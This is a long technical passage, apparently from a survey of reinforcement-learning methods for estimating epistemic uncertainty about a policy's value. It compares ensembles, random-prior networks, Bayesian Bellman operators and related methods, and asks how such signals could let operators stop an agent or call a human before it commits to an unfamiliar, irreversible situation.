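Another way to estimate uncertainty about an untried action is to measure how much several models disagree about it. Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, train models that represent the distribution of returns in different ways. Some learn probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns, and others learn the returns at fixed quantiles. The local uncertainty is the average distance between the models' predicted distributions. If one model assigns probability 1 to a return of 40 and another assigns probability 1 to a return of 60, the distance is 20.

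All the models learn from a shared target, so they could agree with one another even if the target were wrong. Their disagreement is therefore a measure of one-step error. To account for later errors, Zanger and colleagues train another network to predict a bonus, B, with the target

D(s,a) + γB(s′,a′)

where D is the disagreement. The discount is γ because these distances scale like standard deviations. Their proof adds up the errors using the triangle inequality, which doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent. The sum should therefore hold up better than a sum of variances in the loop with one unknown reward, although it overstates the effect of independent errors.

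On its own, this bonus network would have the same problem with untried actions as the Atari agent. Zanger and colleagues therefore split its output into two parts:

B(s,a) = B_raw(s,a) + D(s,a)

The network learns only B_raw, and the agent calculates D directly from the models. The added term is called an intrinsic reward prior. Because the agent can calculate D without trying the action, the target for the preceding state now includes the disagreement about an untried action. If D is 10 for action b in state 3 and B_raw is zero there, the bonus is 9 for action a in state 2 and 8.1 for action a in state 1, which are the correct standard deviations.

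However, the prior covers only the first untried step. If b led to a row of five unexplored rooms, each with a disagreement of 10, the discounted sum from b onwards would be 41. The prior would supply 10, and the other 31 would have to come from B_raw, which has no training data there. OPIQ can avoid the problem by setting C to the largest possible future value, but that gives the same large bonus to an untried action with little at stake.

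On DeepSea grids up to 100 cells wide, the method's median regret was roughly half that of the methods it was compared with. In a first-person maze built from the video game *Doom*, it was the only method to find the goal with all ten random seeds in all three versions of the maze. A plot of the bonuses during DeepSea training shows that propagation keeps the bonus at the starting state high while much of the grid is unexplored, even after many visits, when the models no longer disagree about that state. A variant without propagation explored much less effectively, although it also trained its models independently. None of the reported comparisons removes only the prior, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

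### Why shared weights bias the uncertainty

A count or a measure of disagreement fills the gap in the target, but the network still has to represent consistent uncertainties across many states. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that common approximations can't generally do this. Their argument starts from a condition that any valid value uncertainty must satisfy. For a deterministic policy π,

Var[Q(s,a)] = Var[E(r + γQ(s′,π(s′)))]

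where the variances are over the network's uncertain weights and the inner average is over rewards and next states. A similar equation must hold for the mean. If either fails, the network's mean and variance don't match those of any probability distribution over environments, and Flennerhag and colleagues call them biased.

This condition explains their Theorem 1, which is about networks with a distribution over only the last layer's weights. Each state-action pair adds its own conditions, and a limited number of weights can't satisfy them all. For the same reason, they criticise methods that give every weight in the network an independent posterior.

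Suppose a network for the three-state chain has two uncertain weights. It predicts the first weight for a in state 1, the second for a in state 2, and their average for b in state 3. The correct variances for these predictions are 66, 81 and 100. If the weights are independent, their average has a variance of (66 + 81)/4, or about 37. Perfect correlation between the weights would raise this only to 73. Larger variances for the weights would correct the third variance but make the other two too large. A third weight used only for b would solve the problem, but a network with a separate weight for every state-action pair is a table.

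The theorem shows that a bias exists but doesn't establish its size or direction. Flennerhag and colleagues cite results on DeepSea as evidence that the bias matters. Several posterior-sampling methods did well on the ordinary version of the grid but much worse when some moves went wrong at random. Their own method, which rewards an exploring agent for disagreement about TD errors, performed almost optimally on both versions.

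In another comparison, they replaced disagreement about TD errors with disagreement about values, and performance fell. They attribute the drop to bias, but another possible reason is that using disagreement about values as a reward counts later uncertainty repeatedly, as QU-SAC does.

Their remedy doesn't solve the problem of the untried action either. Suppose half the value functions predict +10 for b in state 3 and the other half predict −10. After enough training, the two groups predict +9 and −9 for a in state 2. The TD error on the transition between the states is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for the first group and 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0 for the second, even though their values for a differ by 18. An agent that looked only at disagreement about TD errors would detect no uncertainty on this transition.

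### How uncertainty collapses between clusters of data

DEVOTE, the September 2026 method from Diaz-Bone and colleagues, uses fixed random networks to keep predictions different where there is no data. It makes several predictions for each input x, one for each label z. Each prediction is f(x,z) + g(x,z), where f is trainable and g is a fixed random function, which they call the prior. Training makes this sum match the data for every label, so the predictions all agree at the data points. Elsewhere they should differ, unless f has also learned to cancel g there.

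This can easily happen with the random networks that most earlier methods used. Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained models on three tight clusters of 50 points spread along a line. With an ordinary random network as the prior, the predictions agreed in the gaps between clusters even though they were wrong there. An ensemble without priors had the same problem. The researchers plotted the random networks and found them almost straight over this range. Two points determine a straight line, so if f cancels a straight-line prior at two clusters, the simplest fit cancels it everywhere.

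Their replacement is a sum of cosine waves with random frequencies. A setting called the length scale, ℓ, determines how quickly the function varies. For two inputs a distance d apart, the correlation between the values of the prior is about

exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

With ℓ = 1, this is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Cancelling the prior at one cluster therefore barely constrains its value three units away, so the predictions can still differ there.

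They also tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets, leaving out the middle third of one input's range. They measured how often a badly predicted point from the gap had a higher uncertainty than a point from the familiar range, where guessing would give 0.5. The cosine prior averaged 0.84 with its best length scale, compared with 0.75 for ordinary random networks and 0.73 for the ensemble without priors. But the ensemble without priors was better at ranking errors by size, with an average correlation of 0.30 between its uncertainty and the error, compared with 0.18 for both kinds of prior. So a model can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs without being good at estimating how large its errors on them are.

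### Keeping the prior out of the value estimate

Using f + g as a value function creates another problem. If we substitute the sum into the TD error, the trainable part behaves as if its reward were

r + γg(s′,a′,z) − g(s,a,z)

Suppose the real reward is zero and γ is 0.99. If g is 2 at the current pair and −1 at the next, f trains on a reward of −2.99. If f were a table with enough data, this would do no harm, because f could learn the true value minus g exactly. A neural network fits its targets only approximately, and bootstrapping spreads the errors from fitting these random differences. Diaz-Bone and colleagues describe this as the prior leaking into the reward.

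DEVOTE prevents the leak by dividing the trainable part among three networks. The base network, b, estimates the ordinary value. The corrector, c, learns to cancel the prior on visited pairs. The residual network, ρ, predicts what remains of the prior at later steps. The training loss is the average of

[r + γb(s′,a′) − b(s,a)]²
+ [g(s,a,z) + c(s,a,z)]²
+ [γ(g + c + ρ)(s′,a′,z) − ρ(s,a,z)]²

The first line is ordinary TD learning and contains no randomness from the prior. The second pushes g + c towards zero wherever there are data. The third propagates any remaining g + c back from later pairs. The ordinary TD loss for the whole sum also contains products of these three errors, which allow an error in one network to cancel an error in another. The new loss omits these products, which prevents this. The ordinary loss is at most three times the new one, and if the networks are flexible enough,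 any solution that minimises the new loss also minimises the ordinary one for the same fixed targets.

This also helps with the untried action. The agent can calculate g + c for b in state 3, and the corrector has no data to cancel the prior there. If g + c is +10 for half the labels and −10 for the others, and ρ is zero there, the residual network learns ±9 for a in state 2 and ±8.1 for a in state 1. These values give the correct variances, 81 and 66, even though the data contain no example of b.

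I chose ±10 to match the example.

 

The cosine prior actually has a variance of about 1 before any rescaling, regardless of the action's value. With that prior, the variances would be about 1, 0.81 and 0.66, whether the reward for b was +0.1 or −0.1. The estimate can show that the policy leads somewhere without data, but its size depends on the designer's choice of prior. As with Zanger and colleagues' bonus, ρ has no training data for b, so the estimate may not reflect what lies beyond the first untried step.

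### Testing the estimates on cartpole

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the three-part loss on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value functions, for two million steps. They chose 120 test states by combining six positions of the cart and pole, from balanced upright to hanging at the end of the rail, with 20 speeds of the pole's rotation. They estimated how often the policy visited each state, and labelled the most visited third familiar and the least visited third unfamiliar. To find the true values, they ran the policy 16 times from each state and averaged the returns.

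The three-part loss was better at giving unfamiliar states higher uncertainty than ordinary TD learning, which gave familiar and unfamiliar states nearly the same uncertainty. Its uncertainty also correlated more closely with the actual error in the value. Both improvements held at every length scale tested. On a simulated running robot, however, the three-part loss was better on both measures only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

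Correlation with value error is the more relevant measure for an early warning. A method scores well on the other test by assigning high uncertainty to unfamiliar states, which a one-step novelty score could also do. A correct early warning would even count as a mistake on that test, because the states in the corridor before the uncertain room are familiar but should have high uncertainty. The test also used the same action in every cartpole state, so it didn't cover the case of an untried action in a familiar state.

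Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation errors remain. Both methods predicted values poorly in some rarely visited cartpole states, and the true value sometimes fell outside the predicted one-standard-deviation band. They say these bands are not calibrated confidence intervals, and they offer no theoretical guarantee that the predicted uncertainty is the right size.

### Reachable novelty instead of variance

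These tests used signed residuals, so the spread across labels represents uncertainty about the value. For exploration, DEVOTE replaces g + c with |g + c| in the third part of the loss, and the agent uses the average across labels instead of the spread. This average is a discounted total of the novelty the agent can reach, not a variance, and the cartpole results don't show how well it tracks value error.

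The total also depends on which policy supplies the next action. DEVOTE has one policy for exploring and another for collecting reward, and it trains the residual network on the exploring policy's actions. An operator who wanted a warning about the reward-collecting policy would need to train a residual network on that policy's actions.

The exploration version covered more of a spiral maze and more of the running robot's range of speeds than any method it was compared with, and it matched the best of them on DeepSea. It needed periodic resets, which move the residual network and the exploring policy halfway towards new random weights. Without resets, the agent explored one arm of a U-shaped maze and then stalled, because the networks had stopped adapting as the unexplored region moved. A monitor that used the same network could have a similar problem, and its warnings could reflect what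 was unfamiliar earlier in training.

The best length scale also varied between environments. Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran the agent with four candidates in each environment and chose the one with which it explored best, which was 1 for the maze and 7.5 for the running robot. Operators who want to keep an agent out of an unexplored room can't choose a length scale this way, because the comparison requires the agent to explore.

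## What do bootstrapped ensembles and random-target networks measure?

An agent can pass uncertainty from later states to earlier ones without an uncertainty Bellman equation or a separate bonus network. If it trains several value functions, ordinary TD learning passes their disagreement backwards, as long as each function's training targets use its own predictions. This condition is easy to overlook. Researchers also disagree about what the resulting variance means.

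### Independent and shared targets

In the three-state chain, the recorded data contain only action a, and the policy takes the untried action b in state 3. Suppose an agent trains many value functions on these data. The data don't constrain their predictions for b, so assume half predict +10 and half predict −10.

With independent targets, each value function calculates its target for state 2 from its own prediction for b. With a shared target, they all use the ensemble's average prediction for b, which is zero. The table shows the standard deviation across the value functions after training with γ = 0.9. In the last column, the agent uses a shared target and learns a separate bonus from the disagreement, applying the previous section's correction for untried actions.

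| State and action | Independent targets | Shared target | Shared target plus learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2, a | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 3, b | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, the value functions agree about state 2 because they were all fitted to the same number. If b is really worth +10, each is wrong by 9 even though their disagreement is zero. For this reason, *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger et al.) treats disagreement under a shared target as a local uncertainty and propagates it separately.

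Their bonus bounds only the distance between the ensemble's current predictions and the ones it would eventually converge to. Those final predictions can still differ from the true returns, because each model can represent only certain distributions.

Independent targets have an advantage over the uncertainty Bellman equation because each value function solves an ordinary Bellman equation for one consistent set of predictions, so errors cancel or build up as they should. At the junction with a 10% chance of entering the uncertain room, half the value functions predict +1 and half −1. Their variance is correctly 1, whereas the upper bound was 10. In the loop, a value function that has learned a mean reward of m predicts m/(1 − γ), so the variance across the ensemble is also correct, provided the learned rewards vary as much as they do under the posterior.

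The disadvantage is the amount of computation needed, since each value function is only one sample. The chain shows that disagreement between independent models can propagate backwards, but a few models give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. This imprecision may explain why the variant of Zanger and colleagues' method with independently trained models explored DeepSea so poorly.

### A posterior over values or over Bellman operators

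*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) argues that, whenever the agent bootstraps, it is a mistake to treat each value function in an independent ensemble as a draw from the posterior over values.

In Bayesian regression, each training label is a noisy measurement of the quantity of interest. For a value, such a label would be the total discounted reward from a complete run. A bootstrapped label is r + γQ̂(s′,a′), where Q̂ is the agent's current estimate. This label changes whenever Q̂ changes, so it isn't a noisy measurement of the true value, and so applying Bayes' rule to these labels doesn't give a posterior over true values.

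According to Fellows and colleagues, it gives a posterior over Bellman operators. A Bellman operator is a rule that takes a value function Q̂ and returns a new one:

(BQ̂)(s,a) = E[r + γQ̂(s′,a′)]

The agent knows Q̂, because Q̂ is its own network. It doesn't know the rewards and transition probabilities, so it is unsure what the operator returns.

The corridor shows how different the two posteriors can be. When the door closes, the room is eight steps away. Suppose the agent's estimate of the next state's value is zero. In thousands of earlier runs, this state has always followed and the step has given no reward, so the operator returns zero with almost no uncertainty. But at γ = 0.99, the posterior variance of the value is 85.

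For a fixed Q̂, the variance of the operator's output is essentially Zhou and colleagues' local uncertainty w, the variance of a one-step calculation that holds the next states' values fixed. So a posterior over operators for one fixed Q̂ contains no uncertainty about later steps, and the agent still needs a way to carry that uncertainty back to earlier steps.

In Fellows and colleagues' algorithm, the ensemble does this. Each member has a random perturbation, drawn once at the start, and two sets of weights. The first set changes quickly to fit the labels, and the second is a slower copy that supplies Q̂ for those labels. When training settles, the two sets agree, and each member has a value function consistent with its own operator. Bootstrapped DQN with added random priors works in a similar way. Fellows and colleagues say it draws from the posterior over operators, although its designers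 describe it as drawing a value function from a posterior at the start of each episode.

This interpretation gives a Bayesian reason for the slower copy, called a target network, that many deep reinforcement learning agents use to stabilize training. The copy would have no role if the agent were simply sampling value functions from a posterior.

Fellows and colleagues prove that, as the number of transitions grows, both the exact posterior and their ensemble's approximation of it concentrate on the true operator, or on the closest one the network can represent. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the variance is the right size after 100 transitions, and they point out that the two posteriors describe uncertainty differently with finite data. The theorem also assumes that the actions in the data come from the policy under evaluation. Reweighting can correct for data from another policy, but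 not for an action that never occurs in the data, such as b in the chain.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and swinging up a pole on a cart. Both had rare rewards and a penalty for effort. Their agent solved both tasks with all five random seeds, while plain SAC learned to do nothing. A version of their agent without the slower copies failed at both tasks. On the car task, it at first explored much like the full agent, but its uncertainty estimates stayed unstable as data came in.

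Fellows and colleagues conclude that an agent must sample from the posterior over operators. But target networks also help agents without uncertainty estimates, so more stable TD learning alone could explain the result.

### Does the distribution settle?

Many Bayesian agents alternate between inferring a distribution over values from the current targets and using that distribution to produce new targets. It isn't obvious that this process converges. If the result depended on the starting point, a given data set would have no single posterior.

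van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, represent the two steps by a single operator on distributions over whole value functions. It draws a value function Q from the current distribution, applies the ordinary Bellman operator to it, and adds random noise ε, which represents the uncertainty that limited data leave at each state and action. The noise is independent of Q. The distribution of the results is the operator's output.

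They prove that applying the operator to any two distributions multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. Repeated applications therefore shrink any initial difference towards zero, so every starting distribution leads to the same final one. This holds for any fixed data set, whereas Fellows and colleagues' theorem is about unlimited data.

For a fixed policy and noise with a mean of zero, the mean of the final distribution is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation. Its covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair, satisfies

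Σ = AΣAᵀ + Σ_ε

where A is γ times the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, Aᵀ is its transpose, and Σ_ε is the covariance of the noise. This is a rearrangement of the formula that van der Vaart and colleagues give.

The equation resembles an uncertainty Bellman equation, but it accounts for which errors are shared. At the junction, it squares the 10% chance of entering the uncertain room, so the variance is 1 if we ignore discounting. If both exits led to the same uncertain room, the covariances would raise the variance to 100, which is also correct.

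In the loop, however, it gives the wrong variance. With only one state, A is γ and the variance is σ²/(1 − γ²), the same as the solution of the uncertainty Bellman equation. The operator adds new noise each time it acts, as in Benyamine and colleagues' resampled case.

An ensemble gives the correct variance here if each member draws its error once and keeps it. This comparison is an inference from the equations, and it shows that two procedures can converge with the same amount of noise but give variances that differ by a factor of 199 at γ = 0.99.

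Van der Vaart and colleagues call their distribution "posterior-like" and don't claim that it is the exact posterior over values. They acknowledge that such methods commonly assume normally distributed TD errors, and that this assumption is wrong for many environments. Their theorem settles whether there is a definite distribution to learn from a fixed data set, and Fellows and colleagues show what such learning leads to with unlimited data. Neither result guarantees that the variance for a limited data set is the posterior variance of the value.

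Van der Vaart and colleagues also found a bias in the mean for agents that draw a value function at random and take the action with the highest sampled value. Suppose two actions are both worth zero, and each sampled value is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The higher of two independent samples averages +0.5, so an agent that uses it as a target overestimates the value, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. In a small environment with unbiased estimates of the rewards and transitions, the overestimate grew in proportion to the noise. Drawing two samples, one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value, removed the overestimate. A monitor that evaluates a fixed policy doesn't have this bias because it doesn't take a maximum.

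### A random value function as the target

*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* replaces the ensemble with two networks. Like random network distillation, the method uses a fixed network with random weights, g, and a second network, u, that learns to match g. But u learns g's outputs by TD learning rather than directly, so its errors depend on what happens later.

For each recorded transition, the agent picks the next action a′ with the policy it wants to evaluate. It then calculates a synthetic reward from the fixed network:

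r_g = g(s,a) − γg(s′,a′)

The environment's real rewards play no part. Adding up the synthetic rewards along a path gives

g₀ − γg₁ + γ(g₁ − γg₂) + γ²(g₂ − γg₃) + …

where g₀ is the output at the first state and action, g₁ the output at the second, and so on. Everything after g₀ cancels, so g is exactly the value function for these rewards. The agent trains u by TD learning, with the target r_g + γu(s′,a′), and uses the squared error (u − g)² as its uncertainty.

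We can see what the error does by subtracting g(s,a) from both sides of the equation that u learns to satisfy. If e = u − g, then

e(s,a) = γE[e(s′,a′)]

where the average is over recorded next states and the policy's next actions. If the policy stays within the data until the episode ends, the error is zero at the end and therefore zero all the way back. If the policy takes an untried action, the error there is whatever the two random networks happened to produce, and TD learning carries it back to earlier states.

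The table shows this for the three-state chain, with γ = 0.9 and arbitrary initial outputs. For b in state 3, g is 2 and u is 0.

| State and action | Fixed output g | Learned output u | Error u − g | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a | 0.5 | −1.12 | −1.62 | 1.31 |
| 2, a | −1 | −2.8 | −1.8 | 1.62 |
| 3, b | 2 | 0 (untrained) | −2 | 2 |

The synthetic reward in state 2 is −1 − 0.9 × 2 = −2.8. The next value of u is zero, so u learns −2.8 there. The TD errors of u and g are both zero. Both functions are consistent with the recorded transitions, and Zanger and colleagues use the difference between them to measure what the data leave undetermined. If the policy instead took action a in state 3, the synthetic reward for that final step would be g(3,a), u would learn it exactly, and all the differences between u and g would disappear.

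The squared error shrinks by a factor of γ² per step, although γ² appears nowhere in the algorithm. In the 20-step corridor at γ = 0.99, the score at the start would be 67% of the score in the room, so the agent would get a warning before the door closes.

The method is called universal because both networks also take a description of the policy or task as input, so one trained pair can score both a policy that enters the room and one that turns back. In a longer chain, Zanger and colleagues varied the probability that the policy chose an untried action. The squared errors, averaged over 128 outputs, followed roughly the same pattern as the variance of 128 separately initialised value functions. Both were high early in the chain, where the policy still had many chances to take the untried action, and low near the end.

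### The equality with ensemble variance

Zanger and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, half the expected squared error equals the variance across an infinite ensemble of independently initialised value functions. The proof relies on a simplification that applies to extremely wide networks. When such a network trains in very small steps, its final prediction for any input is its initial prediction plus a linear function of the initial TD errors on the data.

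All the value functions in the ensemble train on the same rewards, which shift every final prediction by the same amount and so don't affect the variance. The ensemble's variance is therefore the variance of the initial predictions after the linear correction. The error u − g undergoes the same correction, but without rewards. It starts as the difference between two independent random networks, so its variance is twice that of one network, which is why the squared error has to be halved.

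A single pair of networks still gives only one random draw. If u and g happen to produce similar outputs for b, the agent can underestimate its uncertainty about b. Under the idealised conditions, a single draw has a 25% chance of being less than a tenth of the true variance. Giving the networks several independent outputs reduces this risk. Zanger and colleagues prove that the average over M outputs is as precise as the variance of an ensemble with M + 1 members, even though the outputs share their hidden layers.

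The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, infinitesimal training steps that use all the data at once, and training that runs to convergence. The data and the policy must stay fixed, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that explores or improves while it learns. It also assumes the networks don't learn new features, and it leaves out target networks, which Zanger and colleagues used in their experiments. In those experiments, where agents had to reject tasks they couldn't do, the method used networks of practical size and worked about as well as large ensembles.

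The proof also requires that the data and the network don't interact in a way that makes TD learning diverge. Suppose a network has a single weight and predicts that weight for one state and twice the weight for the next. If there is no reward and γ = 0.9, a weight of 1 gives a prediction of 1 and a target of 1.8. Training raises the weight, but this raises the target even faster, so the weight grows without limit. The error can then become huge for reasons unrelated to missing data. Zanger and colleagues note that TD learning on a fixed data set can diverge in practice too, and that layer normalisation, which controls the size of a network's internal signals, can help.

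### Coverage and posterior variance

The equality with ensemble variance doesn't make the squared error a posterior variance. Zanger and colleagues state that when the data sufficiently cover what the policy does, u can recover g exactly and the error vanishes. The equation for e suggests that, in a table, one recorded try of each state-action pair the policy can reach through the recorded transitions is enough. The following examples are inferences from the construction, not published results.

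Suppose an action leads to one of two familiar states, worth 100 and 0. The agent has tried the action four times and reached each state twice. The policy's actions from both states are well covered, so e is zero in both, and its average is zero whatever the transition probabilities are. With a Beta(2,2) posterior and no discounting, the posterior variance of the action's value is 500. After 100 more tries with equal numbers of each outcome, the variance falls to 24, while the error remains zero.

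A rare transition is a more serious problem. If the same action leads to a dangerous room one time in a hundred, four tries will probably miss it. The room then appears in no training target, and the error is zero even though the policy will sometimes take the agent there. A Dirichlet prior that included the room would still assign some probability to reaching it.

With neural networks, the error won't reach exactly zero because training stops after a finite time. Some error may remain at rarely visited states and shrink with further visits, as it did for random network distillation in the digit experiment, so the method could behave partly like a visit count. But the remaining error would depend on the training procedure, and there is no reason for it to match the posterior variance.

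An ensemble whose members differ only in their initial weights has the same blind spot, because every member learns the same averages from the same data. Bootstrapped DQN partly avoids this by training its networks on different parts of the data, which statisticians also call bootstrapping. If each value function learned from its own random resample of the four tries, the variance of the estimated values would be 625, which matches the figure from Mannor and colleagues' classical formula. But if all four tries had led to the state worth 100, every resample would be identical and the disagreement would be zero, while the posterior variance under a uniform prior over the probability would still be 198. Resampling also provides no information about an untried action, for which an ensemble needs different initial weights or random priors.

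Rewards drop out of the variance, so the squared error has the same limitation as a novelty value. It doesn't depend on how much is at stake. The scale of the score depends on the random initial weights, so an operator would have to choose a threshold by experiment.

The size of the score doesn't match the probability that the policy will leave the data. At the junction, the policy has a 10% chance of entering the unexplored room. The error at the junction is a tenth of the error in the room, so the squared error is a hundredth. Now suppose the policy is certain to enter one of ten unexplored rooms, each equally likely and with independent errors. The errors partly cancel, and the expected score is a tenth of what it would be for a single room, ignoring discounting. The variance of an average should behave this way, but an operator who wants to stop the agent from leaving the data at all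 might set the threshold too high to catch either case.

### Disagreement between a model and a value function

An agent that already has a learned model of the environment and a learned value function can get an uncertainty signal without training anything else. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) estimate the value of a state in several ways. One estimate comes directly from the value function, and the others add the model's predicted rewards over one or more steps to the discounted value of the predicted state that follows. A correct model and a correct value function would give the same answer each time, so the standard deviation of the estimates is a sign of error. In a small grid world with one corner excluded from the training data, the disagreement spread from that corner to states further away as the number of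 model steps increased from 1 to 20. The paper presents the signal as an easily obtained by-product of model-based agents and doesn't claim that it is better than an explicit ensemble. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the model and the value function can be wrong in the same way. If both predict zero reward in the unexplored room, all the estimates in the corridor agree. If only the model predicts a reward there, the estimates will disagree before the agent reaches the door only if the agent runs the model far enough ahead to reach the room.

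## When would an early warning beat a reaction to novelty?

Many of the signals described so far can rise before the agent reaches the one-way door. To use one, an operator has to turn it into a rule for stopping the agent or calling a person. Stopping early takes up somebody's time and may keep the agent from doing something useful, so it is worthwhile only if stopping later would do less good.

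### Three stopping rules

A reactive trigger stops the agent when its current situation is unfamiliar. If n(s) is the one-step novelty score, the rule is

stop if n(s) > τ

where τ is a threshold. An anticipatory trigger stops the agent when its expected future is uncertain, even if the present is familiar. The simplest version has its own threshold for the standard deviation of the value:

stop if √U(s) > τ

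Another version also considers how good the future looks on average:

stop if V̄(s) − κ√U(s) < V_stop(s)

Here V̄(s) is the posterior mean value of continuing, V_stop(s) is the value of stopping now, and κ sets the weight given to uncertainty. With κ = 0, the agent stops whenever stopping has the higher expected value.

We can try the rules on two versions of the corridor. In the first, the door closes after 12 steps. From then on nobody can reach the agent, and it will receive +10 or −10 whatever it does. The second version has no door. The agent can stop inside the room, call somebody and walk back out. It receives the +10 or −10 only if it carries on. Stopping gives a reward of −1, so V_stop is −1, and the discount factor is 0.99.

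| Rule | Where the agent stops | With the door | Without the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score above a small threshold | Step 20, in the room | Too late | In time |
| √U above 5 | Step 0 | In time | In time, but 20 steps early |
| V̄ − √U below −1 | Step 0 | In time | In time, but 20 steps early |

The anticipatory rules work only if their settings are well chosen. √U rises only from 8.2 at the start to 9.1 at the last step before the door. A threshold of 9 would stop the agent at step 10, but a threshold of 9.2 would stop it at step 12, just after the door closes. If κ were 0.1 instead of 1, the last rule would never stop the agent, because V̄ − 0.1√U doesn't fall below −1 even in the room.

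Both anticipatory rules also stop the agent at the same place in the two versions, because U and V̄ describe a policy that enters the room and carries on. The door doesn't affect that policy and matters only to an agent that might stop later.

### What a call is worth

If the operator knows no more about the room than the agent does, calling early gains nothing on average. The agent can turn back without penalty or go in for an expected reward of zero, while calling carries a penalty of 1. An operator who dislikes risk might still want the agent to turn back, but the agent could do that without calling.

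A person who knows what is in the room can send the agent in if the room is worth +10 and turn it back otherwise. This gives an average reward of 5, or 4 after subtracting the penalty for the call. The table shows the expected total reward, ignoring discounting.

| | Call before step 12 | Call in the room |
|---|---|---|
| With the door | 4 | −1 |
| Without the door | 4 | 4 |

An early call gains 5 when there is a door and nothing when there isn't. In general, reacting to an unfamiliar situation is good enough if help arrives before the agent is committed. With the door, the agent is committed after step 11, but the unfamiliar room doesn't appear until step 20, so even instant help would be too late.

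Delays in getting help can have the same effect as a door. A robot that can safely stand still has time to wait for an answer, but a car moving at speed may not, and stopping suddenly on an unfamiliar road could itself be dangerous. If the agent in the corridor can't pause and a person needs five steps to respond, the agent must call by step 6. √U is 8.7 at that step, so a threshold of 9 would no longer be low enough.

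Reacting is clearly better when the agent often doesn't reach the unfamiliar state. Suppose a junction leads to the doorless room with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a familiar one. Over 100 runs, an operator who calls a person before the junction makes 100 calls, while one who waits until the agent reaches the room makes about 10. Calling before the junction loses 0.5 per run on average, while waiting gains 0.4.

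Calls can also delay one another. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can pass queries to busy experts. It proves that deferring to an expert is optimal when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds a threshold that depends on the time and the current queue. An operator with a busy team might therefore set V_stop lower than one whose team is idle.

### An agent that expects to ask later

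U depends on the policy, and an agent's policy might include asking for help when the agent reaches the room. The prospect of that help reduces the uncertainty beforehand, which seems to undermine the early warning.

In the doorless corridor, an agent that asks an informed person on arrival ends up with +9 if the room is good and −1 if it is bad. The standard deviation is 5 in the room and 4.1 at the start, both half of what they were for an agent that carries on without asking, so a threshold of 5 on √U no longer stops the agent.

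This is the right result, since the agent can get help on arrival at no extra penalty. With the door, asking in the room only adds the penalty for asking, so the agent ends up with +9 or −11. The standard deviation is still 8.2 at the start, and the same threshold stops the agent in time. The dependence on policy is useful here, because calculating U for a policy that includes future requests for help shows the difference between the two corridors that the original calculation missed.

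The lower estimate is correct only if someone responds. If the policy assumes a response within one step but nobody is on duty, the agent can reach the room with twice the uncertainty the rule allowed for.

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, build future requests for help into the decision itself. Their agent follows a fixed treatment policy and can hand a decision to a clinician at a cost c. It samples environments from a posterior and calculates two values in each. One assumes that the agent acts now, and the other that it defers now. Both assume that it may defer again later. The rule is

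defer if P(V_act < V_defer − c) > τ

where the probability is over the sampled environments. The agent works backwards from the end of the episode, so it already has an estimate of where it will defer later when it considers an earlier step.

Their expert chooses only the next action, but the corridor is simpler if we let an informed expert finish the run. With the door and a penalty of 1 for deferring, acting at step 11 is worth +10 or −10, while deferring is worth +10 or 0 before the penalty. Acting is worse by more than the penalty in half of the environments, so the agent defers if τ is below 0.5. At step 10, it loses nothing by walking on and deferring one step later, so it waits. Without the door, it waits until step 20 for the same reason.

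This avoids needless early stops, but it leaves no margin for error. If the agent's model places the door one step too far away, the call comes too late. An agent whose model includes the expert's response time would call earlier. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires values in every sampled environment.

Joshi and colleagues leave the choice of c to people who know the risks. They suggest a smaller value in critical care than in treating chronic illness, because deferring too late can cause irreversible harm.

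### Good surprises and bad ones

Variance is the same whether a surprise is good or bad. A room equally likely to be worth +10 or +30 has a standard deviation of 10, and so does a room equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A threshold on √U below 10 would stop the agent before both rooms, although either outcome in the first is better than stopping.

Including the mean solves this particular problem. With κ = 1, the first room has a lower estimate of 20 − 10 = 10, which is above the −1 for stopping, so the agent goes in. The second room has a lower estimate of −10, so the agent stops. This is a good reason to prefer the rule with V̄ to a threshold on √U alone.

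The rules based on V̄ and U don't help with lopsided risks. The earlier room had a 1% chance of being worth −99.5 and was otherwise worth about +1. A room with a 1% chance of being worth +99.5, and otherwise worth about −1, has the same mean and standard deviation. All the rules therefore treat the two rooms alike, though most operators would worry more about the first.

Joshi and colleagues' rule uses all the sampled values, but it measures only how often acting is worse, not how much worse. With τ = 0.05, it would let the agent into the first room because the probability of disaster is only 1%. To prevent this, an operator would need a lower τ or a rule based on the worst plausible outcomes.

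### A small chance of disaster

At a junction with a known 1% chance of leading to the +10 or −10 room, the standard deviation of the value is only 0.1, so the agent would continue under almost any threshold. Zhou and colleagues' upper bound gives a standard deviation of 1, because it multiplies the room's variance by 0.01 instead of 0.01². This looseness hurts exploration, but it makes the bound more sensitive to rare branches, although still not very sensitive.

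There is a reasonable defence of the small number. A 1% chance of losing 10 is worth −0.1 on average, and an agent that stopped for every such risk would get little done. If the room could be much worse, the reward should reflect it. With possible values of +10 and −1,000, the standard deviation at the junction rises to about 5.05. But this defence works only if somebody anticipated the disaster and gave it a suitably large negative reward. Even then, if the chance of reaching the room is 0.1%, it adds only about 0.5 to the standard deviation at the junction.

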